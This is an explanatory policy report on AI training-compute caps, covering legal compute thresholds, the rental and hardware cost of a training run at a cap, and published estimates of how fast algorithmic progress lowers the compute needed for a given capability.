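# Falling training costs and the number of actors able to exceed a compute cap

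## What a compute cap is and why it gets cheaper to break

A compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Its advocates want to prevent, or at least delay, the building of systems far more capable than people. The limit stays fixed until legislators change it, but the cost of reaching it falls as chips deliver more computation per dollar. Developers also find ways to get the same ability out of less computation. A training run that only a few companies can afford when the cap takes effect will later be affordable for mid-sized firms, and later still perhaps for universities and small states, so enforcers will have more parties to watch.

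### Counting the computation in a training run

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called an architecture. During training, computers run data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. A training run is this process from start to finish, and for the largest models it uses tens of thousands of chips.

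The word "compute" covers both the chips and the work they do. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second and so completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 6,000 for two months. In practice it would need somewhat more, because chips seldom work at full speed.

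There is less agreement on which compute to count than on the unit. Developers first put a model through pre-training, on a huge body of general data, and then through post-training, which sharpens particular skills. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. When they wrote, fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead counts the compute used for everything a developer does to enhance a model before release. The choice matters little for a reporting rule but could matter a great deal under a cap, because a developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and keep improving the model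 through post-training.

### Why anyone would limit compute

The case for a cap usually starts from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. People can check the work of a system about as capable as they are, but they may have no way to check one that is far more capable. For this reason, some researchers and politicians want capability held near human level until alignment is better understood. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* They reasoned that even an obedient system could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions.

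Others who take the danger seriously reject a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would reach advanced AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks developers can build it safely if they slow down.

Advocates of restraint want to keep AI models below a certain level of ability, called a capability ceiling. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing a finished model comes after the training that a cap is meant to prevent. Ability can also increase suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training.

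Compute is easier to measure and control. A developer can estimate the FLOP in a training run beforehand from the architecture and the amount of data, and has good reason to, because the budget depends on it. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. With the same methods, a developer can't use less compute without making the model less capable. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this gives anyone trying to restrain frontier AI development a good deal of leverage.

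Compute is still a crude proxy for danger. It predicts a model's error rate, which predicts what the model can do, which in turn predicts the harm it might cause, but each of these relationships is loose. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A cap aimed at large general-purpose models would not cover them.

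### Thresholds in law, caps on paper

Most rules that mention FLOP set a compute threshold above which a developer may go ahead but takes on some duty, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. A cap is the strictest kind of threshold because it bans any training run above the number. Some proposals combine the two, with inspectors watching any run above one figure and a ban above a higher one.

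President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first working compute threshold. Companies had to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and report their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the state has since passed SB 53 and New York has passed the RAISE Act, both with thresholds of 10^26 operations. A 2025 Senate bill uses the same threshold and, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would put every system above it through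 a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who do not comply.

Heim and Koessler think thresholds of this kind are the right use of compute. Because compute is a crude measure, they would use it as a filter to pick out models for closer study, attach only light duties to it, and leave heavier decisions to tests of what a model can do. They also hold that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A cap goes against this advice by attaching the heaviest possible consequence to a rough proxy, and advocates sometimes want it set low as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Defenders of a cap can answer that a filter is only useful if the tests behind it are reliable and come in time.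 If a single untested model could do irreversible harm, forbidding some harmless runs may be justified.

No government appears to have a compute cap of this kind in force at the end of 2026. The many calls that year to "pace" AI development came closer, though most did not propose limits on compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as control over when AI above a specified capability level gets built. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a law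 that would let regulators block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds if safeguards do not keep up, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Two proposals limit compute or come close to it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that a company should use no more than 15% of its compute for research into greater capability. They roughly estimate that this would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. Because the limit is a share, the compute it allows grows with the company's stock of chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, treats restrictions on companies' inputs and methods, including compute, as the most representative form of pacing so far.

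None of this looks close to becoming federal law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Amodei's essay credits the White House with a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, but that is far short of a shared limit on training.

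Politicians and executives mostly talk about limiting what AI models can do, but lawyers have mostly written the limits in floating-point operations (FLOP). To enforce a capability ceiling before a model exists, a government would probably have to convert it into a number of operations, and the right number changes every year.

### From money to ability in two steps

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of why. An actor, meaning any firm, university, state or group that could carry out a training run, spends an amount of money i. Hardware turns the money into a compute budget b, a number of FLOP:

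b = f_h(i)

Algorithms then turn the compute into performance p:

p = f_a(b), and therefore p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here is something a researcher can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, and they improve less smoothly than performance does. Over time, f_h yields more FLOP for the same money because chips get better and cheaper, and f_a yields more performance for the same FLOP because training methods improve.

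Because of this improvement, a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, for rich and poor actors alike (the performance effect). In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor is the first to reach some "Capability X". A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, when the large investor has already moved on to something better, and eventually a private individual can train a model with Capability X too. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before poorer groups catch up a critical period, in which governments can prepare defences. They also accept that it may be rational to lengthen this period by keeping irresponsible actors away from compute.

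The paper starts with a simple model whose assumptions are known to be false, then relaxes them one at a time. The first is that budgets stay constant, although the leading companies had been doubling their spending on training compute about every two years, which widens their lead. The second is that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, although frontier developers have become more secretive, which slows the access effect. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The last is that actors have only the models they train. In reality, access is easier because an actor can download a model whose developer has released the parameters, or steal one, without training it. A very large training run also takes skilled engineers as well as money.

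### A fixed cap and a capability ceiling

In this model, the price of breaking a cap of F operations is F divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Only hardware progress, f_h, affects that number, so a better algorithm does not make 10^26 operations cheaper to carry out. The price of passing a capability ceiling is the number of FLOP needed to reach the forbidden level of performance, divided by the same FLOP per dollar. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed while better hardware raises the FLOP per dollar, so the two rates of progress multiply.

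Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 200-fold. Over roughly that period, the compute per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, these trends amount to factors of 4 and about 40, which together would cut the cost about 160-fold, close to the actual fall. The cost of a fixed number of operations would have fallen only to a quarter, while the cost of the fixed ability fell to less than a hundredth. Image classification is a small and heavily optimised task, so these rates need not carry over to large language models, but as long as algorithms keep improving, the cost of a fixed ability will fall faster than the cost of a fixed number of operations.

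Even if every developer stopped at exactly F operations, the best lawful model would still improve each year, because f_a(F) rises with better methods. After four years at the ImageNet rate, a run at the cap would match a run 40 times as large using the original methods.

A cap would also shrink the largest investors' lead. In the uncapped model they keep it because they apply each efficiency gain to a larger budget. Pilz and colleagues note that the lead shrinks where performance reaches a natural limit, as it did in recognizing handwritten digits, because the access effect continues after the leaders can no longer improve. A legal cap would work in much the same way, since it would hold the leaders' training runs at F while cheaper chips let smaller actors reach F. The leaders would still have more chips for running finished models. But Pilz and colleagues rely on the leaders' better models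 to find and fix weaknesses before less capable models can exploit them, and if training runs were equal, that protection would be weaker against anyone who ignored the cap.

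## What a training run at the cap costs, and how fast computation gets cheaper

How soon smaller actors can reach a cap depends on what the operations cost them. For a training run of F operations, the price is

cost = F ÷ (s × u × 3,600) × p

Here s is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, p is the price of using one chip for an hour, and u is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips sustain over the run. The factor 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

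Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is a good yardstick for the cost of a training run because many companies rent it out. It performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which developers have done much of their training. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At full speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed, would take about 280,000 H100-hours and cost about $650,000.

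No large run reaches full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta reported that it trained the largest version of Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, which ran at 38% to 43% of their peak speed. At 40%, the run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 H100-hours and costs about $1.6 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, takes a hundred times as many hours and costs about $160 million. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 320 H100s for the smaller run and 32,000 for the larger. An inexperienced team that reached only 20% of peak speed would pay twice as much.

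The cost also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the thresholds in American and European law count both equally. At the same utilisation, a developer training in 8 bits would therefore pass 10^26 FLOP for about $80 million. A developer trying to stay under a cap has an incentive to use wider numbers instead, because they give more precision per counted operation.

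### What the price of the final run leaves out

These figures each cover one successful run. Before that run, developers test designs at a smaller scale and abandon some runs partway, and they pay research staff throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model at under $6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, consider that figure misleadingly low. DeepSeek improved V3 by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and left out the cost of the stronger model.

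Casper and his co-authors would count everything a developer spends to develop a model, including discarded attempts and the training of any "teacher" model. They would exempt work that only reduces risks, as well as models and data that anyone can download for free. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has recommended leaving out discarded attempts. This choice affects how large a final run a cap allows. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP covers the whole project, and a developer uses three operations on experiments for every one in the final run, the final run can't exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

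Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of developing several large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their company shares, accounted for 29–49% of the total, AI chips for 23–32%, other server parts for 15–22%, the network connecting the chips for 9–13%, and energy for 2–6%. They assumed that the whole project used between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. If the multiple is two and staff account for 40% of the total, a project built around a $160 million run costs about $530 million.

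A follower would probably pay less than that. The companies in the study pay high salaries because they compete for a small number of researchers, and they have to find out for themselves which designs work. A team that copies a published design needs fewer experiments and fewer people, so its total cost should be closer to the cost of the final run. It would still have to pay at least that much, and more if it didn't already know how to keep thousands of chips working together.

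### The long trend in chip prices

Analysts usually track improvement in chips through price-performance, the computation per second that each dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years among 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models) released between 2006 and 2021. It doubled about every 2.1 years among the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, and work from 2023 on AI chips also gave a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

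Those older figures count operations on 32-bit numbers. Chip designers have since put much of their effort into narrower formats, so the figures understate what AI developers gained. A newer estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, adjusts for this. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that using narrower numbers does not by itself raise a chip's score. For each quarter since 2023, it then divides the combined performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips, and the most widely bought ones have the most weight.

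On this measure, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years.

For each rate, the table shows how long a tenfold fall in cost would take and what a run that costs $160 million today would cost in five years.

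| Trend | Doubling time | Tenfold fall in cost | Price after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | $40 million |
| GPUs typical of machine learning | 2.1 years | 7.0 years | $31 million |
| Epoch AI, low end (36% a year) | 2.3 years | 7.5 years | $34 million |
| Epoch AI, central estimate (49%) | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | $22 million |
| Epoch AI, high end (66%) | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | $13 million |

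At any of these rates, a run that only the largest companies can afford today would cost a tenth as much sometime in the 2030s, even if training methods didn't improve.

Three years of data are a weak basis for a forecast because price-performance improves in bursts. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation. The fitted line therefore depends heavily on one change of chip generation, though a longer comparison gives it some support. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is also growth of about 49% a year.

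The average also covers buyers in very different positions. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own use, gives almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. An outsider renting a TPU would pay Google's margin as well. Epoch AI also leaves out the price of the server around each chip and uses the speed on the chip's specification sheet. Small actors, who cannot commission their own chips, can expect less computation for their money than the best figures suggest.

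### The reversal of 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and covers chip purchases. Many actors would rent chips, and rents rose in 2026.

They had fallen for more than two years before that. According to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By March 2026 the range had risen to $2.00–2.70, with the same midpoint as in the spring of 2024. That rise reversed about a year and a half of decline in five months. The article that supplied the $2.35 figure puts the same rise at almost 40%, from a low of $1.70.

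Both demand and supply contributed. SemiAnalysis describes a rush for chips from companies running AI coding agents, image and video generators and freely downloadable models, when AI developers had raised a great deal of money to spend on compute. On the supply side, memory prices rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or dropped new data-centre projects. AI companies renewed their contracts on old H100s instead of letting them return to the market, and by March it was hard to find any for rent.

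Prices have stayed high since. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a calculation by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that, between January and October 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and 120% for the newer B200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest H100 price, $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $205 million, compared with about $120 million at the October 2025 price.

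These numbers are less exact than they look. EconoTimes does not identify the index behind the $2.95 or the contract length it covers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that, in the same week of October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. A cost estimate based on advertised prices would have been almost 30% higher than one based on transactions. A daily benchmark may help. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division publishes reference prices for commodities such as natural gas, has begun daily assessments of what it costs to rent an H100 and three newer Nvidia chips in the United States.

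Renters have not been able to avoid the increase by switching to newer chips. In the November figures, a B200 cost $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as an H100, although its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is only a little over twice as high. The H100 therefore provided more operations per dollar at peak speed. Part of the B200's premium probably pays for its larger memory and faster links, which help it run closer to its peak on large models. The quoted prices are also uncertain. For the B300, a still newer chip, EconoTimes gave $10.85 an hour, while the trading start-up Liquid Compute, quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), gave $7.19 for the same month. Even the lower figure was 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

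### Why rents and chip prices move apart

The rent for a chip has to cover much more than its purchase price. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Cloud companies often assume a useful life of six years, and spread over every hour of that period, the price is about 50 cents an hour. The rest of a $2.35 hourly rent pays for the server, the network, the building, electricity, staff, idle hours, interest and profit. A shortage of any of these inputs can raise the rent while the chip's price stays the same.

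Rents also rise as soon as there is a shortage, because owners need months to install new machines. SemiAnalysis found in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When capacity is plentiful, owners compete to keep their machines busy, and rents fall quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI's price for an H100 fell by 13%, while the midpoint of one-year rents fell by 44%. Rents therefore exaggerate the trend in both directions, and neither the steep fall before October 2025 nor the rise after it is a good guide to the next decade.

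A company that bought its chips in 2025 can keep training at 2025 costs, although it gives up the rent it could have earned from them. A newcomer has to pay the current price. High rents therefore hold back new actors more than established ones, and when rents fall, many newcomers may become able to exceed a cap within a short time.

### When prices might fall again

How fast computation gets cheaper depends heavily on memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is built for very fast access, and manufacturers make it on the same production lines as ordinary memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, and that AI data centres will take about 70% of the supply in 2026. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabyte memory chip rose from $8.70 in October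 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis* (2026).

Unnamed sources in *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, say sellers have also raised the price of whole AI servers by 20–30%, and in some cases by 45%, months after customers had signed for them. If such increases are widespread, price-performance in 2026 will probably look worse than the trend to 2025, at least for buyers of complete servers.

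Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last:

- Sanjay Mehrotra, the head of the memory maker Micron, expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, Engadget reports.
- The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products, thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.
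- The research firm TrendForce expects memory prices to stabilise in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, as new factories open and high prices put off buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026) sets this against manufacturers' warnings of a shortage until 2029 or 2030.
- The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow considerably in 2027, Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, reports.

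The later dates mostly come from companies that sell memory, which gain if customers believe the shortage will last. Jason Chen, who runs the computer maker Acer, has accused suppliers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer buys memory and would gain from lower prices. TrendForce and Sigmaintell have less at stake, which is a reason to lean towards their dates. The memory industry also has a history of building too many factories during shortages. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors worrying about this in July.

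These forecasts don't cover rents, and cheaper memory would lower rents only if demand for AI eased or new data centres caught up with it. Rents can also fall for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. The B300 price that Liquid Compute gave had fallen 7% from $7.72 in the preceding weeks. The company's chief executive attributed the fall to new American export rules, which had left Asian data centres with machines they could no longer rent to Chinese customers.

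If rents stay where they are until the end of 2028 and then follow Epoch AI's central trend, a run at the cap would cost a tenth of its present price in about 2034 instead of 2032. A glut could make up some or all of the lost time, so the shortage is better seen as a delay of a year or two for newcomers than as a change in the trend.

### Limits on the trend itself

Even with new memory factories, the long trend could also slow because shrinking transistors, which used to be the main way chip makers got more computation per dollar, has become harder and more expensive. In 2022, some industry analysts predicted that each transistor made with the most advanced process at TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, would cost more than one made with the previous process. If so, newer chips can still be faster, but more of the gain has to come from better design or from larger chips, which cost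 more to make.

AI developers have also gained speed by using narrower number formats. Moving from 32 bits to 16, and then to 8, roughly doubled the operations per second each time, but developers can't keep halving the width for long before the arithmetic becomes too coarse to train a good model. Epoch AI's measure excludes this gain, but a legal cap that counts every operation alike does not. As long as formats keep narrowing, the price of reaching the cap will therefore fall faster than 49% a year would suggest.

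Memory may also limit how much of a chip's speed a training run can use. A chip whose peak speed doubles will not do twice the work if data reach it no faster. In the formula, s rises but u falls, so the cost of the run falls by less than the rise in peak speed would suggest. This is one reason to expect trends in peak performance per dollar to overstate how fast real training runs get cheaper.

Chip sellers' profit margins leave room for prices to fall even if chips stop improving. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second for each dollar Google pays for it, against an average of 1.4 × 10^12 for the chips that companies bought at the end of 2025. If competition forced other sellers to roughly match that performance per dollar, the average cost of computation would drop by about 60%. An actor able to design its own chips, or a state willing to sell them at cost,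 could get part of that reduction before competition lowered prices.

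## How fast the computation needed for a given capability falls

Each year, better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. This software progress, like cheaper chips, helps actors trying to pass a capability ceiling. If software progress runs at 3× a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

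Published estimates of the yearly fall range from about 1.6× to about 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60×. Much of the spread is uncertainty, but the high and low figures also tend to describe different actors. A frontier developer, meaning one whose models are the most capable in existence, has to find better methods itself, while a developer some way behind can learn from models that others have built. The speed at which later developers get cheaper access to an existing capability is called catch-up progress. It matters more for a cap because it determines how soon many actors can do what one actor has already done.

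### Two ways of measuring it

The direct method is to choose a level of capability, usually a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and list the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than any earlier model at that level. A straight line fitted to these models' compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate of decline.

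*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checks this method against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 46-fold in a year.

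The other method fits an equation to many models at once. A simple version comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the amount of capability that a given multiplication of compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. As b rises, a developer needs less compute for the same C. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of

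exp(Δb ÷ k)

Their central values, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, give a fall of about 6× a year. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. They count as progress any growth in output that growth in inputs can't explain. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything the researcher leaves out of the equation or gets wrong in it.

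An equation can use data from far more models than a line through a few record-setters, but the researcher has to assume a particular relationship between compute and capability. The result is also very sensitive to k. If k were 0.12, the value from one family of models, the same Δb would mean that the compute needed falls about 12× a year instead of 6×.

### What the studies found

For years *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) supplied the standard figure. It used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months. That is 2.8× a year, which most people round to 3×. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× down to 1.8× a year. The abstract of the published conference version gives a 90% interval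 of 2 to 22 months, or 64× down to 1.5× a year. The study covers pre-training only. Amodei's guess in 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was a similar 4× a year.

Studies of later models have had to deal with benchmarks that stop distinguishing the best models within a year or two, because those models answer nearly everything correctly. To avoid this problem, Ho and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of each family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. Together, the three families gave a 6× yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, but separately they were consistent with anything from 1× to 50×.

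They also tried several variations. Tracking the models with the best software, instead of the most capable models, gave 9×. Estimating k from every model in the data gave 2.7× to 3.5×, but they expect that method to come out too low because it attributes some of the gains from better software to compute. A regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Drawing lines through record-setters gave a median of 10×, but estimates for single capability levels ranged from 2× to 400×, and they consider this the less reliable approach.

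Scher prefers this method because it assumes less. He measured capability with an index that averages ten widely used benchmarks. For each of twelve levels of the index, he fitted a trend line to the computation needed to reach it, using models from March 2023 to September 2025. The median trend was a 16× fall per year. An average that gave more weight to the trends he trusted more was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. For catch-up progress in the following year, he forecast about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

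A larger data set gives a similar spread. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5× a year. The compute used by the smallest run that could reach a low fixed score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers. It fell almost 8,000-fold with small developers included, though the paper mentions this second result without publishing the details. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023, those falls amount to about 6× and 60× a year.

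Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, has since weighed most of this evidence in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls 10× a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He warns that his guess might change from day to day.

The last column of the table shows how long the computation needed for a capability would take to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 at each rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed cap is 10^24 FLOP.

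| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5×–64× | 4.4 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | – | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Most capable models | 6× | 1×–50× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI essay | All training, best guess | 10× | 2×–50× | 2.0 years |
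| Scher, median line | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | – | 1.7 years |
| Scher, forecast | Catch-up, the year ahead | 20× | 2×–200× | 1.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57× | – | 1.1 years |

Even the newer estimates mostly reflect pre-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training, which also produces large gains. According to the Epoch AI essay, the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute on some benchmarks. That was a one-off gain, and nobody has enough data to say how often such gains occur.

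### How far to trust the numbers

A trend line through record-setting models often depends on very few of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The more likely explanation is that xAI had used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. A developer will reduce compute much faster when matching an inefficient leader than when matching an efficient one, so a single average may describe neither case well.

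Scher tested how much his result depended on such models. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, his weighted average dropped from 57× to 44×, but his median stayed at 16×. He also removed record-setting models one at a time, and in eight of the nine levels with enough models for this test, the fall stayed above 7× a year whichever model he left out. A true rate of 3× is therefore hard to defend for this period unless the compute figures are wrong. They may be, and the errors don't cancel out, because a model is more likely to set a record if its compute has been underestimated. An early version of his analysis gave 200× a year because the figures for a couple of models were wrong.

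The measured rate also depends on the capability level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image-recognition task halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. These rates are equivalent to yearly reductions of about 3× and more than 200,000×. The second figure is not a credible trend, because it is based on an accuracy level that only a few recent models had reached.

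Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching gain in capability, because developers train models on material that resembles the tests and test questions leak into training data. Ho and colleagues (2025) compared how models did on benchmarks that large developers publicize and on benchmarks that they ignore. Models did better on the publicized ones by the equivalent of about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, but a gap that small could easily have arisen by chance. Training for the test therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the progress among well-known models. It could matter more for the small models that set records for low compute, since a good score is often their main selling point.

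Another objection is that reasoning models save compute in training but use more every time they run. To complete the tests in Scher's index, the older Qwen model wrote about 8.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and produce), while the newer one wrote about 60 million. At typical prices for each model, the tests cost about $3.40 for the older one and $38 for the newer one. But Scher also compared the two base models, before the training that teaches them to reason, and found them about equally capable, so most of the elevenfold saving in training compute seems to be real.

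The extra running cost matters more for some uses than for others. Scher cites research in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which would hardly deter an attacker. The extra cost would matter to a company that wanted thousands of copies of a model doing long research projects. A limit on training compute does not account for this cost.

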